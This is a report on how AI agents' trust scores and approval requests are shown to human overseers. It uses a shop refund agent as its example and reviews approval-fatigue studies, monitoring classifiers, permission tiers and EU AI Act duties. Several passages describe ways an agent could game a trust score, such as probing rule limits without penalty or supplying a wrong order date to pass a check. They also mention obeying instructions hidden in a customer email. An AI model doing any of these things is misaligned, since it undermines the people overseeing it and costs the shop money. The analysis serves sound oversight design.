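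Of the five scores, only self-assessment has a flag that shows whether inactivity has lowered it. Only self-assessment and judgment come with the date of their latest evidence. Effectiveness and precision have neither, although by default they decay fastest. When an idle agent's effectiveness score drops, the counts beside it might still be 26 and 4, and nothing would explain why the score had changed.

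A low-confidence flag appears when the agent has fewer than 20 sessions. In the example, the flag is off because the agent has 30 sessions, even though its judgment score depends on only three escalations. A plain-language sentence that includes its own count is a better warning than a flag with a fixed cut-off. The sentence for judgment includes the number of escalations and the fact that a person stopped the session after one of them.

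The sentence for self-assessment is not as good. It describes the agent's confidence as well calibrated because the rules permitted 82% of its high-confidence actions. A hurried reader may miss that the rules refused the other 18%. The 82% figure would also show good calibration only if the agent had declared a similar level of confidence, such as 80% rather than 95%.

The overall sentence, "This agent has a strong behavioral track record across 30 sessions," is the weakest because it omits what kind of work the record covers. In the example, the agent is asking for help because it faces an unfamiliar situation, where its record in familiar ones is weak evidence. Sato recommends separate records for different types of work, but the summary has no field for scope or expiry date. It lists pending recommendations about the agent's authority but has no advice for the approver on the decision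 at hand.

The summary does well on one of the five questions, how often the agent has failed, at least at reaching its goals. It only partly covers recency and change, and an approver would have to look elsewhere to learn what the agent may do and what to do now.

### Reporting rules and intent separately

An approver also needs to know which parts of a signal are facts and which are estimates. Bhatia and Neuman argue that current systems blur the two when they describe an action as "verified". Before an agent acts, a system can check whether the action would follow the rules, for example whether a refund is under the limit and uses a permitted tool. The answer is yes or no, and the operator can confirm it afterwards. But the system can only estimate whether the action would do what the user wanted.

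Bhatia and Neuman give two reasons for this second claim. First, intent has no formal definition, so an action can't be checked against it exactly. Second, nobody can confirm a match later, because the user's state of mind is unobservable. Feedback is only a rough guide, since it depends on how things turned out and on what the user will tolerate. They therefore want systems to report a pass or fail for the rules and, under a separate label, an estimate of how well the action matches the user's intent, with its uncertainty stated.

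One of Bhatia and Neuman's examples is Verifiable Intent, an open standard that Mastercard and Google released in 2026 for purchases by agents. It uses cryptography to bind a purchase to limits on the amount, the merchant and the time. It also carries the user's open-ended instructions, but is not presented as enforcing them. Bhatia and Neuman consider the engineering sound but worry that the name will lead users and regulators to think the harder problem is solved.

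They anticipate the objection that an estimate nobody can validate just relabels the problem, and reply that it at least shows the user the uncertainty. That is true only if the user can also see where the estimate came from. A display with "Rules: pass" and "Intent match: 0.87" would be clearer than before, but the 0.87 would still need a scope, a count and a date.

For narrow tasks, Bhatia and Neuman are also too pessimistic about checking. Staff can use the courier's records and the shop's refund policy to verify afterwards whether a parcel was late and how much the shop owes for that. The shop can then report a failure rate among checked refunds. The customer's wish remains uncertain, because someone who wrote "please sort this out" may have wanted the parcel and not the money. For that, the shop can have somebody ask the customer.

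If an agent asks every time, people see too many prompts and approve them without reading. Bhatia and Neuman would therefore require more certainty for actions that are hard to reverse. The agent might guess what the customer wants when it drafts a reply, which staff can discard, but ask before it cancels an order for the last item in stock.

### Three earlier signals and what replaced them

An accurate trust signal can still mislead people. Since the 1990s, browsers have displayed a padlock to show that their connection to a website is encrypted. *It builds trust with the customers* (von Zezschwitz, 2022) reports that 89% of 1,880 people surveyed online had misconceptions about what the padlock means. In the survey that RTÉ describes, some respondents thought it meant that a site was trustworthy or free of viruses. This mistake is dangerous because most phishing sites also use encrypted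 connections, according to iTnews' *Chrome to drop lock icon showing HTTPS status*.

In May 2023, Google announced in the Chromium Blog's *An Update on the Lock Icon* that it would replace Chrome's padlock with a neutral icon of two sliders. According to Google's explanation, quoted in BetaNews' *Google is changing the lock icon in Chrome*, the company wanted to stop people from associating the lock with a page's trustworthiness and to treat security as the default.

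A "Rules: pass" label on a refund could mislead in the same way. If the shop's software blocks every refund that breaks a hard rule, every refund the manager sees has passed, so the label adds no information. A busy manager may still read it as "this refund is correct". It is safer to name the checks, for example "the order exists and the card matches it", and to highlight exceptions. A badge for verified identity needs the same care, because readers may take it for a sign of good conduct.

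The US government's colour-coded terrorism warnings failed in a different way. From 2002, the national threat level was one of five colours, from green (low) to red (severe), and it never dropped below the middle colour, yellow. When it rose to orange, people learned that the danger was greater, but often not where it was or what they should do. In April 2011, the Department of Homeland Security replaced the colours with the National Terrorism Advisory System. Its alerts describe a particular threat, recommend steps to take and expire on a stated date unless the department extends them.

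But specific alerts require specific information. By late 2015 the department had issued no alerts under the new system, and it added bulletins for more general threats. An operator may face the same problem when an agent's behaviour looks odd but nobody yet knows why. A dated notice that staff are checking more refunds this week would be better than silence or an unexplained drop in the score.

The third precedent, US credit law, concerns the person affected by a decision. A lender that refuses credit must give the applicant its specific principal reasons or notify the applicant of the right to request them. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the lender cannot simply say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. Hood defended secret formulas for agent trust by comparing them to those of credit bureaus, but even when a lender keeps its formula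 private, the applicant is entitled to a reason.

The credit score analogy is looser for a refused refund, because the trust score describes the shop's agent rather than the customer making the claim. If the shop holds back a refund because its agent has a low score, it can usefully tell the customer that a member of staff has to review the claim and when the review is due.

### Rewriting "Trust: 0.87"

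For the support agent's small refunds, the manager's screen could replace "Trust: 0.87" with this statement (the figures are illustrative):

> The agent may issue late-delivery refunds of up to $50 without approval until 31 December. Staff checked 420 of these refunds at random between 1 September and 30 November and found 8 wrong. In 6 cases the parcel had arrived on time, and in 2 the amount was wrong. The agent has not changed since 1 September, and its error rate shows no clear change. You do not need to do anything now. If the agent changes or this notice expires, you will need to approve each refund yourself.

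The statement gives "8 of 420" because a percentage alone would not show how much evidence it rests on. It counts failures rather than successes because the manager has to decide whether the failures are tolerable.

Writing the sentence about change takes judgement. Suppose staff checked 140 refunds each month and found 2 errors in September, 2 in October and 4 in November. The number doubled in November, but even with a constant error rate, at least 4 of the 8 errors would fall in that month about a quarter of the time, so a "declining" label would be premature. The operator's more detailed view should show the monthly figures and prompt staff to check more refunds in December.

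The expiry date is useful even if nothing goes wrong. Without it, the statement would still be on the screen next June, and a reader would have to notice that the evidence was seven months old. The statement should expire while the manager would still accept the evidence.

A request for approval needs a different text, because the manager is deciding about one refund. It might look like this, again with illustrative figures:

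> The agent has proposed an $80 refund for a parcel that arrived six days late. The order exists and the card matches it. The amount is over the agent's $50 limit, so it needs your approval. The customer is probably owed this amount. Since 1 September, staff have checked 40 late-delivery refunds between $50 and $100 and found 5 wrong. The shop may not be able to recover the money once it is sent. You can compare the delivery date with the courier's record before you approve.

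The first paragraph gives the results of the rule checks, and the second is presented as an estimate. The good record on small refunds is left out because it is outside the scope of this decision and would make the request look safer than the evidence warrants. The manager can also act on the advice in a few seconds, which would not be true of "Review carefully."

### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to legally requiring that agents be legible, although it does not mention trust scores for them. According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the Act does not treat agents as a separate category, but its rules for AI systems and general-purpose models cover them. The Commission describes its thinking on agents as preliminary.

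Articles 13 and 14 apply only to high-risk systems. The Act calls the company that supplies a system the provider and the organisation that uses it the deployer. In the shop's case, the deployer is the operator. The European Commission's *Article 13* requires the provider to make the system transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The system's instructions must be concise, complete, correct and clear. Among other things, they must give the system's purpose, its limitations, its tested and expected accuracy, and any known circumstances that could affect that accuracy. They must also describe changes the provider planned in advance, the measures for human oversight, and any mechanism for collecting and interpreting logs.

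Article 14 concerns the people who oversee the system. The European Commission's *Article 14* lists what the provider must enable them to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies
- stay aware of the tendency to rely on its output too much
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
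- interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that leaves it in a safe state

Both articles could apply indirectly to a trust score. If the overseers of a high-risk agent rely on a score to decide when to step in, an unexplained 0.87 would barely help them understand the agent's limits or interpret its output. But the accuracy figures in the instructions would not pass the legibility test on their own, because they report what the provider found in testing and expects in use, while the manager needs to know how the agent did last month.

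The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, set the current dates:

| High-risk system | Articles 13 and 14 apply from |
|---|---|
| Systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as employment, education, essential services and law enforcement | 2 December 2027 |
| Products, or safety components of products, under the EU laws listed in Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

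High-risk systems already on the market by then come under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

An agent that screens job applicants is probably high-risk, while one that refunds late parcels probably is not, since its purpose is not among the uses in Annex III. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* summarises the Commission's draft guidelines, which may still change. In them, the Commission says that a system's intended purpose decides its category, even if a person approves the results. The Commission would also assess linked agents as a whole if their joint actions serve a high-risk purpose, so a company could not avoid the rules by dividing the work among several agents.

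Some duties apply to ordinary agents too. Since 2 August 2026, agents intended to interact with people have had to meet Article 50's transparency rules, which include letting people know that they are dealing with an AI system. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) points out that providers may also have obligations under other laws, including the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the Cyber Resilience Act and the revised Product Liability Directive. The GDPR can also apply to a trust record. Sato notes that a personal assistant's record may count as personal data if the agent's identifier leads to a particular user.

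### What a short summary loses

Any short statement leaves something out, and the omitted part may be what matters. "8 of 420 wrong" could describe an agent that overpaid eight customers by $2 each or one that sent eight refunds to strangers. The manager would treat these agents very differently.

That contrast suggests that a summary is too short if two records that call for different actions would produce the same text. This is why the rewritten statement includes the types of error. If any refund had gone to a stranger, that should come first. A line can be cut if no plausible value of it would change what the reader does. For refunds, this rules out the agent's average response time and the second decimal place of a composite score.

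The shop can link the statement to the operator's figures for each scope, and those figures to the individual refunds that staff checked, so the details left out of the statement are still available. An approver with half a minute will read only the statement, so anything that should stop a refund has to be there.

Some situations may have no adequate short summary. Bhatia and Neuman leave open how to inform a person when too many agents have handled a task for anyone to understand all of it under time pressure. The original user may also be asleep or offline. In such cases the system should not ask for quick approval. If waiting does no harm, it can hold the action until someone has time to read the details.

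### Whether publishing the method invites gaming

A readable trust signal shows what the operator counts, so an agent or its supplier could improve the count without improving the work. Sato's draft makes all its rules public and penalises one such tactic, making trivial requests for help. Sato also considers whether an agent might declare low confidence in actions it expects the rules to refuse, but sees no benefit in this because a refusal after low confidence earns no credit. However, the agent also avoids the heavy penalty for a refusal after high confidence, so it could probe the limits of the rules without lowering its self-assessment score.

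How much an agent can cheat by knowing a trust score's formula depends on what the operator measures. Indirect measures, such as stated confidence or the number of reversals, are easy to manipulate. A count of wrong refunds in a random sample is much harder to manipulate, because even an agent that knows how the count works can lower it only by issuing fewer wrong refunds or by making wrong ones look right to the people who check them.

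The shop can therefore publish what it counts, for which actions and over what period, while keeping secret which refunds staff will check and which claims are planted tests. The five questions can be answered without those details. An auditor needs to see them, but only after the checks are complete.

It is harder to decide what to show customers. If the shop announces that its agent refunds up to $50 for late parcels without human approval, some people will make false claims for $49. The signal shown to customers should leave out the limit and how often checks happen, but still give the reason for a decision and a way to contest it. Secrecy will only slow determined fraudsters down, since they can find the limit by making a few claims of different sizes.

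## Whether people act on the signals they are shown

A manager can understand every line of a request for an $80 refund and still approve it without checking the delivery date against the courier's record. Most of the evidence on how people act on such signals comes from programmers who supervise coding agents and from online experiments with paid volunteers. Hardly any of it concerns trust scores themselves, since researchers have mostly studied permission prompts, confidence figures, warnings and an AI's observed performance.

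### Approval fatigue

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a manual mode in which it asks the user before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that people who click "approve" often enough stop paying close attention to what they approve, which it calls approval fatigue. At the time of that post, users accepted 93% of the prompts. By August 2026, the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

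If nearly every command is safe, a careful reviewer will approve nearly every command, so a high approval rate does not prove that people are careless. To measure attention, someone has to plant a request that reviewers should refuse.

Anthropic ran a study with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks in an environment built for it. The testers knew they were in an evaluation but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm.

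The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. A classifier, an AI model that reviews each action in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers stopped only 6 commands that the classifier would have allowed, so using both would have caught 943 and missed 110. The testers' refusal rate for dangerous commands also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

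The gap is large enough to be hard to dismiss, but the study has weaknesses. The testers had no project of their own to lose, which may have made them less careful than real users, although knowing about the evaluation may have made them more careful. Part of the fall from 17% to 5% could also reflect differences between testers, since those who click through quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner. The planted commands were also obviously dangerous. An earlier version of the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than its user wanted.

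Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it sells Claude Code, built the classifier, and published the comparison to explain why it was making the classifier the default. Its second comparison is weaker because users chose between manual approval and the classifier themselves, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of the manually approved ones contained a serious harmful action the user had not explicitly asked for, against 2.4% of those the classifier reviewed. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

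Many users avoid permission prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents that work with files, and finds that the way users reviewed actions contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts per session.

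People who don't read approval prompts may still be supervising the agent. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who use coding agents, found that those who watch the agent's output and interrupt it when necessary review approval requests less closely. For them, the prompt may be a second check on something they have already seen. But only 20% of the developers logged or audited what their agents did, so most would have had trouble finding out later what they had missed.

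Some people may not intend to check. In *Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026) tested a system that drafts literature reviews and pauses at certain points until the researcher approves its work. After using it for about 15 minutes, 22 of 63 participants rated their trust in its summaries and reports "without additional human checking" at 4 or 5 out of 5, while 22 chose 3 and 19 chose 1 or 2. A compulsory approval step adds little protection if the person approving the work already expects to say yes. However, the participants were volunteers, mostly students and researchers, and the study recorded their stated attitudes without observing whether they skipped any checks.

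### What an approval is worth as evidence

Fatigue affects the trust score as well as the decision. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study based on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, reports that people became less careful over time and clicked through familiar prompts. It concludes that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust.

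Such approvals could badly inflate Schachter's trust score, which settles near (1 − f)/(1 + f) when people reject a share f of an agent's proposals. If every proposal an agent made were dangerous and people refused only 5% of them, as the tired testers did, its score would settle at 0.95/1.05, or about 0.90. That is above Schachter's threshold of 0.85 for acting without approval. In practice people would notice an agent that bad, but a subtler fault, such as refunding parcels that were only nearly late, could go unnoticed for much longer.

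Suppose the shop's agent sends the manager 200 refund requests a month and 10 of them are wrong (the figures are illustrative). If the manager catches mistakes at the testers' average rate, one or two wrong requests are refused and eight or nine customers receive money they were not owed. Requiring approval would cut the error rate from 5% to about 4.3%. A wrong refund may be easier or harder to spot than a dangerous command, so the shop should measure how often its manager catches mistakes by planting a few wrong requests that its payment system will not carry out.

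### Why users reject plans more often

Claude Code users approve almost every permission prompt, but they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before it starts work. A plan describes the proposed work in ordinary language, whereas a permission prompt usually shows a command. This suggests that people do reject proposals when they can understand what they are approving.

Commands can be hard to interpret. According to *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, uninformative prompts contributed to 31 of its 290 reports because they showed the command but not its effect on the user's files. For instance, a prompt to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

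However, the 39% figure doesn't show that legibility made the difference. Users see a plan when changing course is still easy, and they may reject a harmless one because they prefer another approach. Plans may also be wrong more often than single commands. The figure doesn't measure how many of the rejected plans were bad, or how many bad plans users accepted. A proper test would present the same dangerous action to some people as a command and to others as a sentence about its effect, and compare how many in each group refused it.

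### Showing uncertainty in finer detail

In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested whether people make better decisions when they can see exactly where an AI is unsure. They gave 192 people who did not work in medicine eight difficult medical questions, each with an answer from GPT-4o mini. Four of the answers were right and four were wrong. Participants could follow links or search the web before giving their own answers.

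Everyone saw the same answers, but participants were randomly assigned to see different information about the model's uncertainty. One group of 48 saw no such information. A second saw a single bar for the whole answer, a third saw a diagram with a percentage for each step of the reasoning, and a fourth saw the doubtful words shaded in red.

| Uncertainty shown for | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong | Own answer correct |
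|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% |
| The whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% |
| Each reasoning step | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% |
| Each word | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% |

No display improved accuracy, and the differences in the last column could be due to chance. Shading individual words increased how often people agreed with the AI by about six points, whether the AI was right or wrong. Because there were equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the benefit and the harm cancelled out.

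The step-by-step diagram left agreement unchanged, but people who saw it checked less. They clicked a link on 32% of questions, compared with 56% for those who saw no uncertainty, and searched the web on 25%, compared with 34%. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people could judge the answer from the diagram itself. If so, they relied on the model's own description of its uncertainty, which is risky when that description is wrong.

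The experiment does not fully isolate the effect of the level of detail, because the three displays also looked different and their uncertainty figures came from different methods. The researchers also did not correct the model's figures, even where it was confidently wrong, so a better-calibrated model might have helped people more. But a shop that buys its agent from someone else will often face the same problem. If it shades the doubtful words in a refund request, the manager may become more willing to approve wrong refunds as well as right ones.

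*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes experiments by Steyvers and colleagues with 301 participants, in which longer explanations made people more confident in an AI's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* said they gave up reviewing detailed information when they were tired, overloaded or short of time.

### Learning to correct a biased signal

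People may get better at reading a flawed signal with practice. *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) tested this with 200 people over 50 rounds. In each round, participants watched coloured dots for one second, saw the AI's answer about which colour had more dots and how confident it was, judged whether the AI was right, and immediately found out. The two colours had equal numbers of dots, so counting couldn't help and the AI's confidence was the only useful information. The AI was "right" in half the rounds.

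Participants saw one of four kinds of AI. The table shows how often they judged it correctly at the start and at the end.

| The AI's stated confidence | Rounds 1–10 | Rounds 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Centred on 50% | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

With the overconfident AI, the best strategy was to believe it only when it claimed at least about 75% confidence. Participants accepted 62% of its wrong answers at first and 19% by the end. They had much more trouble with the reversed signal. In the last 20 rounds, 44% of participants in that group were still right at most 60% of the time, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups.

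A confidence figure that is always too high can therefore still be useful, as long as it is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. But the experiment made it easy to learn how to use the figures. Someone who used them perfectly would have been right 97% of the time, whereas Rabanser and colleagues found that real agents often misjudge which of their tasks succeeded. Participants also got immediate feedback, but the shop's manager may not learn that a refund was wrong until weeks later, if at all.

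Without feedback, practice seems to help much less. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026), 418 people in the UK rated 15 predictions by an AI that examines photographs of skin for melanoma. Each prediction came with a melanoma score, a reliability score and a map of the parts of the image that had influenced it. Participants never learned which predictions were correct, and the researchers found no evidence that their trust came to match the AI's performance more closely over the 15 cases. The task was also harder and shorter than the one with the dots, so feedback may not be the only reason for the difference.

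That study mainly tested what people should be told before they start. Some participants saw no example predictions, while others saw confident ones, unconfident ones or one of each. A fifth group saw one of each and also learned that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could change the AI's prediction even though the patch of skin was the same. Only this explanation of a limitation had a reliable effect compared with seeing no examples. The effect was small and appeared in the ratings of individual cases but not in a general questionnaire about trust in the system.

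Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than the introduction. That result may come partly from their measure, which was the gap between each person's trust and the AI's performance on that person's set of cases. Even if everyone had given the same trust rating, the gap would have varied between sets, because the AI did better on some sets than on others. In the raw trust ratings, the introduction mattered nearly as much as the cases. The set of cases explained 6.4% of the variation and the introduction a further 5.4%.

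For the shop, a one-off briefing on the agent's weaknesses is worth giving but will not do much alone. Regular feedback looks more promising. When staff audit refunds that the manager approved, they should send the manager the results with the original request, so that the manager can see which details would have revealed the mistake.

### A track record or the agent's word

A trust score is supposed to be more useful than an agent's stated confidence because it rests on measured behaviour. Rabanser and colleagues list as an open question whether measured reliability helps users judge an agent better than its stated confidence does, and nobody appears to have published a direct test.

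The nearest evidence comes from trivia. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, ran two tournaments in which 23 experienced players formed teams and chose AI teammates from a pool of 16 agents. The players knew the agents only by nicknames and had to learn from the games which ones were good. The tournaments tested two kinds of decision:

- **Letting an agent act alone.** On some questions, an AI teammate could answer without asking, and a wrong answer could cost the team points and its chance to answer. Teams could mute an agent to stop it from answering.
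- **Using an agent's advice.** On other questions, the team first gave its own answer. It then saw answers from two agents, each with a confidence figure and an explanation, and made a final choice.

An agent's recent accuracy was the strongest predictor of whether a team muted it. By muting agents, eight of the nine teams scored more points than they would have with their agents left on, and the teams achieved 79% of the gain that perfect foresight would have given them. But 73% of the muting decisions came later than the ideal moment, by which time the agent might already have lost the team points.

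Stated confidence was much less helpful. Players rarely gave it as their reason for changing an answer, and relying on it led to the right answer only 52.3% of the time. One cause is that different people built the agents, so 90% confidence from one agent did not mean the same as 90% from another. A manager who works with a single agent would not have that problem.

This is encouraging for track records, but it is not the missing test. Players used accuracy mainly to decide whether an agent could act alone, and confidence to choose between answers, so the study did not compare the two signals' influence on the same decision. Gor and colleagues also observed players without randomly varying the signals, and they caution that their results do not establish causes.

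Teams in the same study abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when an agent's explanation cited specific clues from the question. When an agent asks a person to approve a refund, the equivalent would be to show the promised date and the courier's delivery date side by side. When one of the two agents repeated the team's own wrong answer, the team failed to switch to the other agent's correct answer 64.5% of the time. Showing a second AI's approval next to a refund request might therefore strengthen a mistaken first impression.

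The supplier of the shop's agent could run the missing test if 300 shops used the agent. It would send each shop one planted refund request that the manager should refuse. A third of the managers, chosen at random, would see the agent's checked record on similar refunds, a third would see its stated confidence, and a third would see neither. With 100 managers in each group, the supplier would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a rise in correct refusals from 14% to 30%. It should also count the sound requests each group refused, because managers who become suspicious of every request are not judging better.

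### Beliefs that carry over from one task to another

Even when readers see a good record for one kind of action, their general impression of the agent also affects how they judge it. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) examines how such impressions form. Its 240 participants worked with the same simulated AI on three tasks, in varying order, for ten rounds each. The AI was right 30% of the time at checking grammar, 60% at planning trips and 90% at answering questions about pictures. In every round, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer, saw the correct answer, and estimated how likely the AI was to be right next time.

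People carried their beliefs about the AI's accuracy from one task to the next. Someone who ended a task with a belief 10 points higher started the next one about 3 to 4 points higher, although the AI's accuracy on the two tasks was unrelated. The AI's actual accuracy on the earlier task did not improve predictions of this starting belief once the researchers accounted for what the person believed that accuracy to be.

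Biswas and colleagues are too strict in treating any carry-over as a departure from rational behaviour. The AI was the same each time, and an agent that is good at one task is often good at related ones. The formula for narrow scopes relies on the same idea when it uses evidence from a broader record. But people may carry trust over without checking whether the two tasks are related. If a month of correct order lookups raises the manager's opinion of the agent by 20 points, the manager may start out rating it 6 to 8 points higher on refunds than the evidence justifies.

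Participants revised these beliefs in the right direction after each result, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, would require. Suppose someone believes the AI is right 60% of the time and gives that belief the weight of five earlier cases. After one wrong answer, Bayes' rule would lower the belief to 60% × 5/6 = 50%, but a typical participant would lower it only to about 55%.

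People's beliefs about the AI's accuracy were also the main influence on whether they let it answer, and those with more confidence in their own ability were less likely to do so. Correcting a trust score may therefore change people's behaviour little for some time. Showing a refund record when someone is making a refund decision ought to reduce the carry-over. The researchers recommend such task-specific indicators but did not test one.

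### Which features have evidence behind them

The table sorts signal features by how well these studies support them. "Plausible" means there is a good argument for a feature but no test of whether it improves decisions.

| Feature | Support | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Quick feedback on whether the agent was right | Strong, in an artificial task | Random assignment, with large gains over 50 rounds (Li and Steyvers) |
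| Fewer requests for approval | Moderate | Testers missed more after many prompts (Anthropic) |
| The agent's recent results | Moderate | Teams used them and gained points, but nobody varied them at random (Gor and colleagues) |
| Specific evidence from the case | Moderate | Teams dropped more wrong answers, again without random assignment (Gor and colleagues) |
| A demonstrated limitation | Weak | A small effect on ratings of single cases (Ventura and colleagues) |
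| The agent's stated confidence | Mixed | Learnable with feedback, but nearly useless for choosing between different agents |
| Uncertainty for each step or word | None so far | Behaviour changed but accuracy did not (Villavicencio and colleagues) |
| Longer explanations | Evidence against | More confidence without better judgment (*Beyond the Steeper Curve*) |
| Effects described in plain language | Plausible | Users reject plans far more often than commands |
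| Whether the action can be undone | Plausible | A proposal in *Let the Agent Do It?* |
| Scope, number of cases, dates and expiry | Plausible | Needed to understand a record, but untested as an influence on decisions |

Much of the statement proposed for the manager's screen falls in the last row. "8 of 420" with a date and an expiry is easier to interpret than 0.87, and the shop loses nothing by showing it. But no experiment here shows that a manager who reads it will refuse more wrong refunds. Until one does, the shop should not rely on a person's approval alone to protect a payment it cannot recover.

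## Turning a score into permissions

Neither a trust score nor a manager who approves requests without reading them can protect the shop's money. The score is an estimate from past cases, so an agent with a score of 0.95 can still obey an instruction hidden in a customer's email, and its score will fall only after the money has gone. The shop therefore needs software outside the agent that refuses certain payments regardless of the score.

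AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* describes such a boundary for an online retailer's customer service agent. A gateway between the agent and its tools checks every request against written rules. It refuses anything that no rule permits, and one prohibition overrides any number of permissions. For instance, one rule permits refunds below $500, and a prohibition stops refunds on orders more than 90 days old. AWS advises against leaving such limits to the agent's prompt, because a hidden instruction or a hallucination can lead the agent to break them. Checks in each tool's code are more robust, but they become hard to audit as the number of tools grows.

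The gateway can apply its rules only to the facts it receives. In this example, the amount and the order date come from the agent's request, so an agent that gives the wrong date could get an old order past the 90-day rule. The shop should take the date from its order records instead.

The exact wording of a rule matters too. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives a rule meant to allow refunds of $500 or less, but it permits only amounts below $500, so the gateway would refuse a refund of exactly $500. That mistake is harmless, but the opposite one would make the shop pay a refund it meant to refuse. The shop should test every rule with amounts just below, at and just above the limit.

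A score can be one condition among several in these rules. The gateway might permit a late-delivery refund of up to $50 if the order exists, the card matches it and the agent's score is high enough, but refuse any refund above $500 whatever the score. If the score is wrong, the fixed limits still cap the loss. Bhatia and Neuman regard it as settled practice in security that a model may propose an action but ordinary code outside the model has to authorise it.

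### AWS's four tiers

The design from AWS that scores an agent from 0 to 100 over its last 50 actions uses the score to place the agent in one of four tiers:

| Tier | Score | Permissions |
|---|---|---|
| Probation | 0–40 | Read and list only, with two tools visible |
| Supervised | 41–70 | Write operations too, but a person approves high-risk ones |
| Trusted | 71–90 | Execute and modify, with anomalies flagged for review |
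| Autonomous | 91–100 | Full access, with an audit afterwards |

Every new agent starts on probation, however well it did in tests. To enter a higher tier, it must keep its score at least five points above the bottom of that tier's range for a whole window of 50 actions. It loses the tier when its score falls to the bottom of the range. It also moves down at once if its safety score drops below the floor or the system detects an injected instruction. The gateway checks the current tier at every tool call, so a demotion affects the agent's next action.

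Suppose the shop's agent is in the supervised tier and its score moves around 71 (the figures are illustrative):

| Score | What has happened | Tier |
|---|---|---|
| 73 | The agent has improved | Supervised |
| 78 | It has held this score for 30 actions | Supervised |
| 78 | It has held this score for 50 actions | Trusted |
| 73 | It has made several mistakes | Trusted |
| 70 | It has made more mistakes | Supervised |
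| 73 | It has partly recovered | Supervised |

The five-point margin stops the agent's permissions from changing every few refunds. Because of the margin, though, the manager cannot tell from a score of 73 alone what the agent may do, so the display has to show the tier as well.

The margin delays demotion when an agent starts making more mistakes. Accuracy makes up a quarter of the score, so if accuracy is the share of correct actions and nothing else changes, each extra mistake in 50 actions lowers the score by half a point. An agent promoted at 76 would have to make ten more mistakes in every 50 actions before it lost the tier. That is far too slow for refunds, so the shop would need the separate floor on accuracy that AWS leaves out.

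The top tier is hard to reconcile with scoped trust. "Full access" doesn't specify an action, amount or type of data, and AWS's rules don't require the evidence for a promotion to come from the kind of work it allows. An agent on probation can only read and list, so the shop's agent could gain the right to issue refunds after a run of good order lookups. More lookups could then help it reach full access, including to tools it has never used. Auditing its first uses of those tools afterwards does little good if the shop cannot get the money back.

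The gateway offers a way around this, because a prohibition can apply at every tier. The top tier is acceptable if "full access" means free use of a fixed list of actions within fixed limits. The shop could also give each scope its own level of freedom instead of assigning one tier to the whole agent, as in this illustrative example:

| Scope | Checked record | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
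| Order lookups | 948 of 950 right | Act alone |
| Late-delivery refunds up to $50 | 412 of 420 right | Act alone, with random audits |
| Late-delivery refunds of $50 to $100 | 35 of 40 right | Propose a refund for a person to approve |
| Refunds for damage | No cases | Pass the claim to staff |

### Who may raise an agent's authority

AWS doesn't mention human approval for promotions, so a faulty score could widen an agent's access before anyone reviewed it. Sato's Progressive Trust draft rules this out. Each agent's credential sets a ceiling on its authority, from 1 to 3. The software may recommend raising the ceiling by one step, but a person must sign the approval and issue a new credential, and operators cannot switch this requirement off. A manager might see one such recommendation a month, compared with hundreds of requests to approve individual refunds, so approval fatigue should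 be less of a problem.

All five scores must reach their thresholds before the software recommends more authority, but one low score or one strongly negative event is enough for it to recommend less. This difference makes sense for the shop because an unnecessary reduction wastes some staff time, while an unnecessary increase can cost money that the shop never recovers. Operators may let the software apply some reductions automatically.

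However, the draft automates the wrong reductions in authority. It gives each recommendation one of three levels of urgency and allows automatic reductions only at the lowest. Strongly negative events, such as a session that ends in a policy violation, have the highest urgency, so a person must approve the reduction. If the shop's agent broke a policy at 7 p.m., it would keep its authority until somebody read the alert, whereas an agent with a slightly low score could lose some authority immediately. Yet the draft's introduction suggests that operators may automate the response to strongly negative events. AWS's immediate demotion is safer. The shop could automatically require approval for every refund after a serious event and let the manager decide the next day whether to keep the restriction.

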